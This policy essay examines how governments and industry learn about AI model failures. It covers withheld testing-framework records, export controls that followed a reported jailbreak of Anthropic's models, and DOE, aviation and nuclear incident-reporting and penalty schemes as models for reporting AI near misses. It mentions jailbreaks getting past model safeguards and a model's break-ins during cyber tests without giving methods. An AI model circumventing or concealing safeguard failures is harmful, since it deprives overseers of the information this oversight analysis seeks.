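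On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text, the participants and the legal authority. It argues in *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) that the public needs these records to judge whether officials are treating companies fairly. The group sued on 1 September. Allen notes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is in effect choosing which companies may release products and which customers get early access. Protect Democracy also needed the records quickly because new models were already going through the review. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) says the records would be useful for only a matter of weeks.

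The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out. The parties then agreed on what the government would produce next. On 30 October it withheld all of that as well, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of 30 records:

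| Records withheld | Pages | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

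The government said it had derived the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists. That is a plausible commercial reason to withhold the names, but it does not explain withholding the entire framework. The Next Web had reported in August that the framework was not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds were. FOIA's national security exemption covers only properly classified information. Both accounts may be right, because an agency can sometimes classify a document after somebody requests it. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

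### Classified results

Information usually becomes a government secret only if an authorised official judges that disclosing it could damage national security. The government must also own or control the information. A 2009 executive order forbids officials from classifying information to hide mistakes or prevent embarrassment.

The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody creates it, unless the government has declassified it. The government has long maintained that the category can include the work of private individuals who never saw a secret document.

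In 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb written without access to classified documents. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the Constitution allows such a ban. An AI model could raise the same problem by combining public facts into a weapon design. If its answer counted as Restricted Data, company engineers without security clearances could not lawfully read the log containing it, even though they might be the only people able to repair the safeguard.

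The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, found a partial solution with Anthropic. They began testing Claude models for nuclear risks in 2024, and NNSA later gave the company a list of warning signs that its engineers could use without access to classified information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The classifier was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests.

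Anthropic also planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. Rivals could then copy the safeguard without learning any nuclear secrets. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how much help Claude could have given a bomb-maker.

Article 8.17 of the Department of Energy's sample Genesis Mission agreement requires a company to submit results that may need classifying and to restrict access to them while the department reviews them. It is one of the few clauses in the sample that would alert the government to a dangerous capability when nothing has gone wrong. But the company must first recognise the danger, and an engineer with no training in classification may miss it.

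A company that follows the article might also have to delay warning another developer. If the department classifies the result, it may not appear in the public record at all, because Article 6.1 bars classified and export-controlled information from reports submitted through the department's public reporting system. The department could reduce this problem by approving an unclassified warning at the same time, such as a notice that a certain version of a model needs stronger safeguards before anyone installs it.

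The chemist's finding does not concern nuclear technology, so it would be classified only if an official decided to classify it. Article 8.17 binds the company, not the laboratory's contractor. The chemist would probably do best to ask the laboratory's classification staff before describing the synthesis to anyone else.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, with stronger safeguards than Mythos 5, a closely related model offered to a limited group. Days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without the department's approval. The ban applied even to foreign nationals in the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive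 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

The government crackdown seems to have been triggered by a warning from Amazon rather than by anything government testers found. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon then told the government about a way around the safeguards, according to a source close to the White House cited by Tom's Hardware. Politico, as summarised by IAPP, also reported that officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof of a security problem. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* adds that executives at other technology companies had raised concerns.

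The evidence is incomplete because the government's letter did not give specific reasons and much of the reporting relies on unnamed sources. Earlier test results may also have influenced officials. Still, none of these accounts describes a CAISI finding as the trigger, and Anthropic's understanding was that somebody had shared one potential jailbreak with the government.

Amazon's motives are hard to judge. It had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it stood to lose from the company's troubles, but it also develops its own models. Whatever its motives, its warning could have been valuable if officials could check it.

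The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. It argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. According to Fortune (2026), officials replied that the technique unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

The two sides also described the negotiations differently. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to act and that the government had imposed the controls reluctantly. Officials called the controls a last resort after hours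 of talks, according to Fortune (2026).

The Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. An independent public evaluation could have helped outsiders judge whether Amazon's finding was serious. CAISI was the obvious body to write one, but the administration had reportedly told it to stop publishing days before.

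### Would developers tell the government less?

Companies that have seen a rival lose its best products within hours may become more careful about what they show the government. CAISI and the office that administers export controls both belong to the Commerce Department. A developer that gives CAISI a model without safeguards is supplying the kind of evidence that could justify a restriction. It might submit models later, volunteer fewer of its own test results or avoid describing an ability in writing.

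The June controls do not prove that this happens, because Anthropic does not seem to have lost its models over anything it disclosed. Developers may even have learned the opposite lesson, that the government can hear about a problem from somebody else. A developer that reports the problem first can at least explain it and offer a fix.

Which lesson is stronger depends on how likely outsiders are to find the problem. In a hypothetical example, an 18-day suspension like Anthropic's costs a developer $10 million a day, or $180 million in total. If the developer reports a dangerous ability, the model has a 5 per cent chance of being suspended, so reporting costs $9 million on average. If the developer stays silent and outsiders discover the ability, the government suspends the model half the time.

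| Chance that outsiders discover the ability | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $18 million | Report |
| 10 per cent | $9 million | Equal |
| 2 per cent | $1.8 million | Stay silent |

Millions of people can look for jailbreaks in a public model, so a company that stays silent about one risks being found out. Hardly anyone outside the company can examine an unreleased model, so the fear of punishment harms disclosure most for the models that the June order was meant to reach. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release instead of early ones. That avoids wasting effort on abilities that may change, but the government may learn late about a dangerous model that a company already uses internally.

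Companies' actions after June give the argument only limited support. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others attended a White House meeting in August, and the companies there agreed to the proposed framework, according to Fortune (2026). Fear of punishment evidently did not silence Anthropic completely, since it disclosed its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests in July.

But a company can join a testing programme without being candid in it, and the threat of export controls may have persuaded some companies to join. Nobody outside the companies and the government can compare what developers disclosed before and after June. CAISI could help by publishing, without naming developers, how many unreleased models it receives each year, how early it gets them and how often developers volunteer their own findings.

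Fear of controls may also affect a model's users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. National laboratories employ many foreign scientists. If a laboratory reported the chemist's finding, some of its own staff could lose access to the model, or the whole laboratory could if the developer had to withdraw it from everyone. The chemist's managers might prefer to tell the developer privately and not inform the government.

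### The case for acting on what the government learns

The government tests models partly to protect people from them. If CAISI learned that a model could help attackers shut down power stations, officials could hardly ignore the finding to preserve their relationship with the developer. If the government promised never to act on test results, a company could also protect a dangerous product from regulation by submitting it for testing. The developer may accept too much risk, because it gains most of the revenue from an early release while hospitals, banks and their customers may suffer the attacks.

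Officials may also have to act before they are certain. Attackers can use a jailbreak within hours of learning about it, whereas a full evaluation may take weeks. An unnecessary 18-day suspension is harmful, but it could do less harm than waiting for proof of a weakness that lets criminals into thousands of systems. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases under a law that sets a transparent, fair process based on technical facts, but it did not think the June directive met this standard.

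The directive was also poorly matched to the danger. Its controls applied only to foreign nationals, though an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. Everyone lost access to the models only because Anthropic had no other way to comply.

A testing agreement could reduce developers' fear without preventing the government from acting. It could specify which findings CAISI must pass to officials who can restrict a model. It could also require those officials to show the developer the evidence and, except in an emergency, give the developer a fixed time to respond. CAISI could keep other findings for research and repair. The existing agreements may already contain such terms, but a laboratory or company that has never seen them cannot rely on them when deciding whether to report a capability.

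## Lighter penalties for laboratories that report their own failures

The Department of Energy has long had a similar problem, because it relies on the contractors that run its laboratories to report failures that it may then punish. It requires them to report many kinds of events, often within hours, and can reduce the penalties for safety violations they find and report themselves.

### Occurrence reports

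The Department of Energy's order *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017) binds operating contractors through their contracts. It sorts reportable events into ten groups, including injuries, nuclear safety, environmental damage and transport, and assigns each kind of event one of three levels.

| Level | Example | Deadline for telling the department's representative | Deadline for the written report |
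|---|---|---|---|
| High | A death | 2 hours | 2 business days, with a final report within 60 days |
| Low | A broken arm | 2 hours | 10 business days |
| Informational | A near miss to an injury | The end of the next business day | 10 business days |

The contractor has two hours from discovering an event to choose its level, and the deadlines in the table run from that choice. An event is discovered when the facility's staff become aware of it, even if they have not yet decided whether they must report it. A contractor therefore gains little by deciding slowly, though a developer might benefit from doing so under New York's RAISE Act.

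Each laboratory applies the criteria through its own procedures, as Berkeley Lab does. The contractor enters its reports in a central database, and the department automatically publishes the final versions. If a report contains classified or other controlled information, the contractor must submit a version without it. Managers at other sites must pass on relevant reports and consider whether a similar event could happen at their own site. The special status reports in the Genesis Mission sample, by contrast, go only to the department.

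The order's near-miss category is narrow. It applies only when something unexpected physically happened and only luck prevented a reportable injury. For example, a contractor has to report a falling wrench that lands beside a worker, but this category does not cover a wrench caught by a safety net, because a barrier worked. Near misses are also at the Informational level, and the department's programme offices may let contractors keep reports at that level in local systems, where other laboratories may never see them.

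The order is much stricter about criticality, meaning a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. A contractor must file a High report if losing one more documented control could allow an accidental chain reaction, even if nobody was in immediate danger.

In August 2025 the Department of Energy adopted a shorter order, *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025), for facilities under its Office of Nuclear Energy, including Idaho National Laboratory. The order has no near-miss category, and its criticality criterion covers only an actual accident. A contractor may still have to report the loss of a safety control as a breach of the facility's technical safety requirements. Field officials must now "consider whether" reports from other sites reach the right people, whereas the 2017 order required them to ensure it. The shorter list may save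 time and focus attention on serious events, but it omits the categories closest to an AI near miss.

### Penalties and reductions under Part 820

The Department of Energy enforces its nuclear safety rules under *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), Part 820 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It can fine a contractor up to $262,614 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. The base penalty is 100 per cent of that maximum at Severity Level I, 50 per cent at Level II and 10 per cent at Level III. Level II covers significant carelessness that could eventually endanger workers or the public.

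The department can reduce the base penalty by up to half if the contractor found the violation and reported it promptly. It can take off up to another half of the base penalty for good corrective action, or add up to half for slow or minimal correction. The base penalty for a Level II violation is 0.5 × $262,614 = $131,307. The table applies the largest possible adjustments, rounded to the nearest dollar.

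| What the contractor does | Adjustment to the base | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the violation, reports it promptly and corrects it thoroughly | −50% − 50% | $0 |
| Reports it promptly, with ordinary correction | −50% | $65,654 |
| Does not report it and corrects it poorly | +50% | $196,961 |
| Does the same, and the department counts ten separate days | +50%, ten times | $1,969,605 |

These figures are not guaranteed, because the department decides each case on its facts. But a contractor can use them to estimate what it might pay if it stays silent and what it might save by reporting promptly. The Genesis Mission sample gives a company no way to make that estimate.

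Leniency towards those who report can fail if a partner avoids looking for problems. Part 820 deals with this partly by penalising contractors for violations they should have known about. The department will generally refuse the reduction for self-identification if an accident reveals a violation that the contractor could have found earlier, even if the contractor reported it. Contractors still have a reason to keep checking after missing earlier chances to find a violation, because the department will normally grant a reduction if their own monitoring finds it before it causes an accident.

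Contractors can report violations through a voluntary database, the Noncompliance Tracking System. They can record less serious violations in their own systems and still receive credit for reporting them if the department has access. They lose that credit if the department later finds they seriously misdescribed the problem. This reduces paperwork without hiding minor problems from inspectors, and it could suit routine AI errors that safeguards block.

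Under Part 820, the department will also generally take no action over wrong information if the contractor promptly corrects it before the department relies on it or questions it. If the correction comes later, the contractor should normally expect some enforcement. A similar clause in the Genesis Mission sample would give the second company a strong reason to correct the inflated 93 per cent alloy score before claiming its payment.

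### When the department refuses a reduction

Staff at Mid-America Conversion Services, which processed depleted uranium at the Portsmouth site in Ohio, used a crane after its inspection had expired. The company noticed the problem the next day and asked for a lower penalty. The Department of Energy refused in its *Final Notice of Violation* (2026) because the company had not identified the management weaknesses behind the problem, such as work orders that staff could not carry out without breaking procedures.

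The refusal makes some sense, because otherwise a contractor could get the reduction by admitting a symptom without fixing the cause. But the same approach would work badly for AI, because even the engineers who built the accelerator agent might not know why it sent a setting ten times too high. An AI agreement could reward a company for promptly reporting the error, and separately for finding and correcting the cause.

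An older case also shows that the reductions are not automatic. EHS Today's *DOE Cites Kaiser-Hill Co. for Nuclear Safety Rule Violations* reports that the Department of Energy proposed a $522,500 penalty and gave a partial reduction for only one violation, which the company had corrected well. The department refused reductions for the other violations partly because the company had failed to report problems.

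Enforcement can also be slow. The Department of Energy's *DOE Cites Mid-America Conversion Services, LLC for Nuclear Safety Violations* (2024) dates the alleged deficiencies at Portsmouth to between 2019 and 2022, but the final notice did not come until January 2026. Two workers at Lawrence Livermore entered a high radiation area without authorisation in July 2025, and the department gave notice of an investigation five months later, according to its *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Lawrence Livermore National Security* (2025).

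The greatest benefit of reporting may be avoiding an investigation. The Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) says that contractors who identify, report and correct violations will not face enforcement unless the actual or potential consequences are significant. The enforcement office issued 18 decisions that year, covering nuclear safety, worker safety and information security. Ten were letters expressing concern, which carry no penalty.

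### The fee a contractor can lose

Most operating contractors also earn a fee for managing their sites, and the department can reduce it after an accident. Under its standard Conditional Payment of Fee clause, the most serious failures cost a contractor between 26 and 100 per cent of the fee it would otherwise earn for the period. A contractor with a hypothetical annual fee of $20 million would lose at least $5.2 million, about 20 times the maximum penalty for a single one-day nuclear safety violation.

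The clause lists self-identification as one of several mitigating factors, but unlike Part 820, it sets no fixed reduction for prompt reporting. A contractor could therefore avoid a penalty by reporting a violation and still lose much more from its fee. Managers deciding whether to report may care more about the fee than about the published penalty reduction.

In nuclear safety cases, the enforcement policy in the Code of Federal Regulations treats penalties and fee cuts as separate decisions, but the Department of Energy sometimes waives a penalty because it has already cut the contractor's fee. In worker safety cases, under *Enforcement* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the department may impose a penalty, which could reach $121,876 per violation as of May 2025, or reduce the contractor's fee, but not both for the same violation. For example, after falling soil and rock injured four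 miners in two accidents at the Nevada National Security Sites, the department imposed no penalty because the contractor had already lost $160,000 of its fee.

Nonprofit contractors run several laboratories, and each contractor's total penalties for nuclear safety violations in a fiscal year cannot exceed the fees the department paid it that year. A university that receives a small fee therefore has less to lose from either sanction and may care more about its reputation or keeping the contract.

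### The ignored warnings at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. Like the research laboratories, it is run by a contractor, which in April 2023 was Consolidated Nuclear Security. That month, the contractor's staff were removing an old machine whose pipes contained sludge and coolant with enriched uranium in them. They should have collected the coolant in narrow bottles, whose shape helps prevent a chain reaction, but they used a five-gallon bucket.

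One worker suspected that the sludge was fissile (able to sustain a chain reaction) and asked to pause the job, pointing out that the team was not qualified to handle such material. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2024), the contractor wrongly told the workers that the sludge was not fissile and told them to continue. After a second request, the contractor wrongly assured them that the "right" people had been called. Nobody notified the shift manager. The officer responsible for preventing chain reactions heard of the concern three days later and confirmed that the material was fissile.

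No chain reaction occurred, but the contractor had lost every documented control against one. It had also missed earlier warnings. After a previous event in another building, it had changed how it instructed workers there but not in this building. It had also removed 13 similar machines before this job. In 11 of those removals, staff had not verified measurements of the remaining uranium as required, and none of the 13 work packages specified who should drain the fissile material.

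The National Nuclear Security Administration found one Level I violation, for failing to respond properly to the problems the workers raised, and six Level II violations. It calculated a penalty of $1,020,000 but imposed none because it had already withheld $1,056,544 of the contractor's fee. At the current maximum, the base penalties for these seven violations would total $1,050,456. The 2024 maximum was slightly lower, so the contractor seems to have received little or no reduction.

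The worker in this case recognised the danger and raised it immediately, but the people in charge dismissed the concern. The same could happen in an AI project if an accelerator operator reported a strange command to a manager who assumed that the agent had been tested. A reporting rule should therefore name someone outside the team who can stop the work.

### Retaliation and weak involvement of staff

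Staff may also stay silent because they fear for their jobs. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined 87 whistleblower complaints from contractor employees at ten Energy Department sites. Its report, *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening*, found that the department had issued only two violation notices for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. It also criticised how the department and its contractors assessed whether employees felt free to raise concerns.

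The 87 complaints do not show how common retaliation was, because some may have been unfounded and many employees may never have complained. But two notices in 20 years would have given staff little reason to expect the department to act. In 2013 the department decided that it lacked the authority to penalise retaliation over nuclear safety.

The department changed its rules in December 2016 so that such retaliation can count as a nuclear safety violation. But the Code of Federal Regulations requires the enforcement director to wait 180 days after the alleged retaliation before acting, and to suspend the case while the employee pursues another legal claim over the same retaliation. These limits avoid conflicting decisions but do little for an employee who needs immediate protection.

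More recent evidence suggests that contractors still don't make enough use of what their workers know. The Department of Energy reports that a multi-year review of how its sites handle safety problems found extensive weaknesses in involving workers, finding causes and correcting problems on time. The department's assessment and enforcement teams are working with far fewer federal staff, but they published 58 assessments of 26 sites or organisations in fiscal 2025. The Genesis Mission sample gives the government access to project records but doesn't provide for regular inspections of AI systems.

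### Do companies report serious violations?

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds, promptly discloses and corrects a violation can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness. The EPA reduces that part by 75 per cent if the company meets every other condition but did not find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and the policy excludes violations that caused serious harm.

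*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Alexander Pfaff and Chris William Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved missing reports or records than pollution. Companies may have hidden the serious violations, but there are other possible explanations. Internal audits may be better at finding missing paperwork, inspectors may concentrate on serious pollution, and the policy excludes some of the worst cases.

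Other studies are more encouraging. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action. They also found some evidence that state laws granting immunity increased disclosure, but none that laws keeping audit reports confidential did. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Those facilities may have been more willing to improve in the first place, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

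Together, these studies suggest that leniency works best when companies already expect inspections. An AI agreement that offered leniency without inspections might mainly attract reports of late paperwork and incomplete model cards. The department could reduce this risk by offering the largest penalty cuts for reports of serious failures and by regularly testing some of the models itself.

### Would these rules catch the accelerator near miss?

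The laboratory rules include a detailed list of reportable events, regular inspections and a known penalty that the department can reduce. The Genesis Mission sample has none of these for AI failures. The Atomic Energy Act allows the laboratories' nuclear safety penalties only against contractors that the department indemnifies for nuclear accidents, and against their subcontractors and suppliers. An AI company with its own funding agreement may not belong to any of these groups. The department could instead write a fixed deduction into the milestone payments, then return half if the company reports a failure promptly and half if it corrects the failure.

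Even so, the laboratory rules would probably not require a report of the accelerator near miss. The 2017 order covers accelerators and makes the operating contractor responsible for reporting "regardless of the performer of the work", so it would not matter that an AI agent sent the command. But the incident does not fit the near-miss category, because the obvious danger was to equipment, nothing physical happened, and the operator probably counts as a barrier.

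The contractor might have to report the agent as a defective item, a category that applies if the defect could endanger workers or disable a safety function. The report must identify the supplier and the model number, so the next laboratory could check whether it was about to install the same agent. But the definition excludes random errors within an accepted level of reliability. If nobody had agreed how often the agent could make mistakes, the contractor could argue that one wrong command was normal.

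The order also lets a facility manager report any event that could concern other sites. This category fits best, but it depends on the operator telling the manager and on the manager's judgement. The report would be at the Informational level, so it might stay in the laboratory's own system. The shorter order that would apply at an Office of Nuclear Energy facility does not include this category.

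Reduced penalties would not help either, because the operator and the contractor probably broke no rule and so would have no penalty to avoid. The operator would still have to complete the paperwork to report the failure.

The criticality rules suggest a better test for AI near misses. The department could require a report whenever an AI system's action left only one safeguard against serious damage. If the power supply had no limit of its own, the accelerator near miss would qualify because only the operator's quick reaction protected the magnets. A wrong setting that the software blocked, with an operator and a hardware limit still in reserve, would need only an entry in the local log.

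## Confidential reporting systems

A reduced penalty does not benefit the accelerator operator, who may still keep quiet to avoid arguing with a manager or being drawn into an investigation. Aviation and the nuclear industry try to overcome this kind of reluctance by promising to keep reports confidential.

Using secrecy to bring failures to light sounds contradictory, but the reasoning is simple:

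1. Staff know about failures that no inspector sees.
2. They stay silent because they fear what will happen if others find out.
3. A promise of confidentiality removes that fear.
4. Whoever receives the reports learns from them and acts.

If any of these steps fails, the promise may achieve nothing except hiding the failure.

### Two near misses that nobody passed on

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood its instructions, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew told the airline, which warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA (2021) traces its reporting system to this accident, because United had no mechanism for sharing what it knew with other airlines.

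In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear reactor in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. They found the fault in time. In March 1979 a relief valve also stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there cut back the water too, because nobody had told them about Davis-Besse, and part of the reactor core melted.

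Both cases show that staff can know about a danger long before it causes an accident, but neither shows that fear kept anyone quiet. The United crew did report, and engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos about the Davis-Besse incident, but nobody had the job of warning the next user. The same is true of the accelerator near miss, where another laboratory is about to install the agent. Promising confidentiality to staff who report would not ensure that the laboratory is warned.

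### NASA's aviation reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it because the FAA can suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that "its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from using the programme. It asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, funded by the FAA and run by NASA.

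Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone operators and others can report incidents to NASA that they were involved in or saw. NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, they send those reports to the authorities with the names attached. If a report describes neither, an analyst may call the reporter with questions. NASA then date-stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also removes the names of other people and companies before adding the report to its public database.

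The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report, and it may not use the report to punish anyone unless an accident or a crime is involved. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if the violation was unintentional and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have filed within 10 days and have no recorded violation in the previous five years. Controllers have a separate programme.

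This limited immunity makes it hard to tell how much confidentiality alone encourages reporting. A pilot who has flown through restricted airspace may file a report mainly to get the immunity, since radar has probably recorded the mistake. The accelerator operator, who has committed no violation, would gain much less from the same arrangement.

By September 2017 NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and was getting nearly 8,000 a month. It had issued more than 6,350 hazard alerts, roughly one for every 234 reports. These figures are good evidence that staff know things inspectors do not, though some staff might have reported without any promise.

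Denmark is a clearer test of whether fear keeps people silent. A 2001 law promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported incidents. They filed 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control*. But the law also made it an offence not to report, so confidentiality cannot explain the whole increase.

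The Danish figures also show why counts of reports do not measure how often things go wrong. Reports of aircraft flying too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50, although the number of such incidents had presumably not tripled. NASA's counts have the same weakness. Several people may report one event while nobody reports another, and pilots who think they have broken a rule have an extra reason to file. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based only on these counts. If a similar system for AI received twice as many reports in its second year, the increase could be a good sign that people had become more willing to report failures.

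NASA cannot order fixes, but it publishes the reports, so airlines and manufacturers can learn from them without waiting for the FAA to act. Nobody can say how many crashes this has prevented, because aircraft, training and radar all improved over the same decades.

### The nuclear industry's institute

After the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects reports of events at reactors, works out the causes and sends the lessons to its members. It also inspects and grades each plant about every two years. The companies' chief executives hear one another's grades, but the public does not. A plant's grade can affect how much it pays for insurance.

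In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argued that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had real influence because the public would blame the whole industry for an accident at any one plant. The well-run companies therefore had a strong reason to put pressure on the others.

Rees's account of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, shows how slowly that pressure could work. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect, and people living nearby had known nothing of its warnings. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company, and its chairman and president soon left.

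Inspectors who promise confidentiality can also miss problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through almost the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid, damage that neither the institute nor the NRC had caught.

### Critical Mass and Argus Leader

The institute gave the NRC copies of its reports on reactor events, on condition that the NRC did not pass them on. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group founded by Ralph Nader, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The NRC refused, and the dispute eventually came before all the judges of the federal appeals court in Washington.

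Until 1992, the court had generally treated business information as confidential only if disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. That year it kept this test for information companies must supply, but adopted an easier one for information they volunteer. According to ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, an agency may withhold volunteered commercial information if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The institute's reports met that test. They relied on candid comments from plant employees, who might have been less candid if they had expected their comments to appear in a newspaper.

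The campaigners feared that an agency and an industry could agree to keep information from the public by treating reports as voluntary when the agency could have demanded them. The majority replied that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on the court, objected in dissent that judges would no longer decide whether disclosure would do harm, as they had under the old test. The outcome would instead depend on the company's own custom, she argued, and no judge would ask whether that custom was reasonable.

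Ginsburg's objection is serious for AI. A developer that has always hidden its failures can easily show that it does not customarily release them, while one that sometimes publishes them may find this harder to show.

The Supreme Court replaced the competitive harm test in 2019, in a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked how much each shop received in food stamp payments. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the Department of Agriculture lost and chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case. The association won by six votes to three. The Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* summarises the ruling as holding that information is confidential at least where it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an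 assurance of privacy. Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

The new test is the same whether or not the company volunteered the information, so an agency can require AI companies to report failures and still promise them confidentiality. This weakens the argument that only a voluntary system can obtain candid reports. The ruling might also make some companies more willing to supply information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019).

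The Department of Energy also keeps some control over what becomes public. If it told companies in advance that it would publish a summary of every failure report, they would have trouble arguing that they had submitted the summary under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether such an assurance is essential. A 2016 amendment to FOIA separately requires agencies to identify a foreseeable harm before withholding a record. The CRADA statute has its own FOIA exemption for joint research results.

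### Sharing among AI developers

The closest AI equivalent to the nuclear institute is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group with which Anthropic planned to share its nuclear classifier. In March 2025 the forum's members signed an agreement to tell each other about certain dangers. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

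- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use what they learn only to make AI safer or more secure, for example by improving their tests and safeguards. This restriction matters because a jailbreak may also reveal something about how a rival built its model. The forum designed the arrangement to comply with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell each other.

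The known results are encouraging but vague. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum announced that members had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures, and used shared information to prepare guidance on requests with both harmless and dangerous uses (*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*). It has not published how many warnings members exchanged, how serious they were or what changed as a result. The full agreement is not public either. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on a discussion forum, finds it unclear how members would enforce the agreement, "if at all", but suggests that companies might share some safety research among themselves that they would not publish.

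The forum agrees that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It argues that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better than compulsory reports do, and recommends that sharing information should not by itself trigger a duty to report. This is reasonable for minor events, since reports of them could bury the important ones. But the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping the compulsory category small.

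Most partners on a shared platform are outside this arrangement. Neither a national laboratory nor a small company that makes a model for alloys is a member of the forum. The forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies and is exploring how to share it with governments.

### The planned AI centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre. Companies in many industries, including banking and health care, already use such centres to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The AI centre would be the first for a technology instead of an industry. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would likely help AI companies share information about threats with each other and brief the government.

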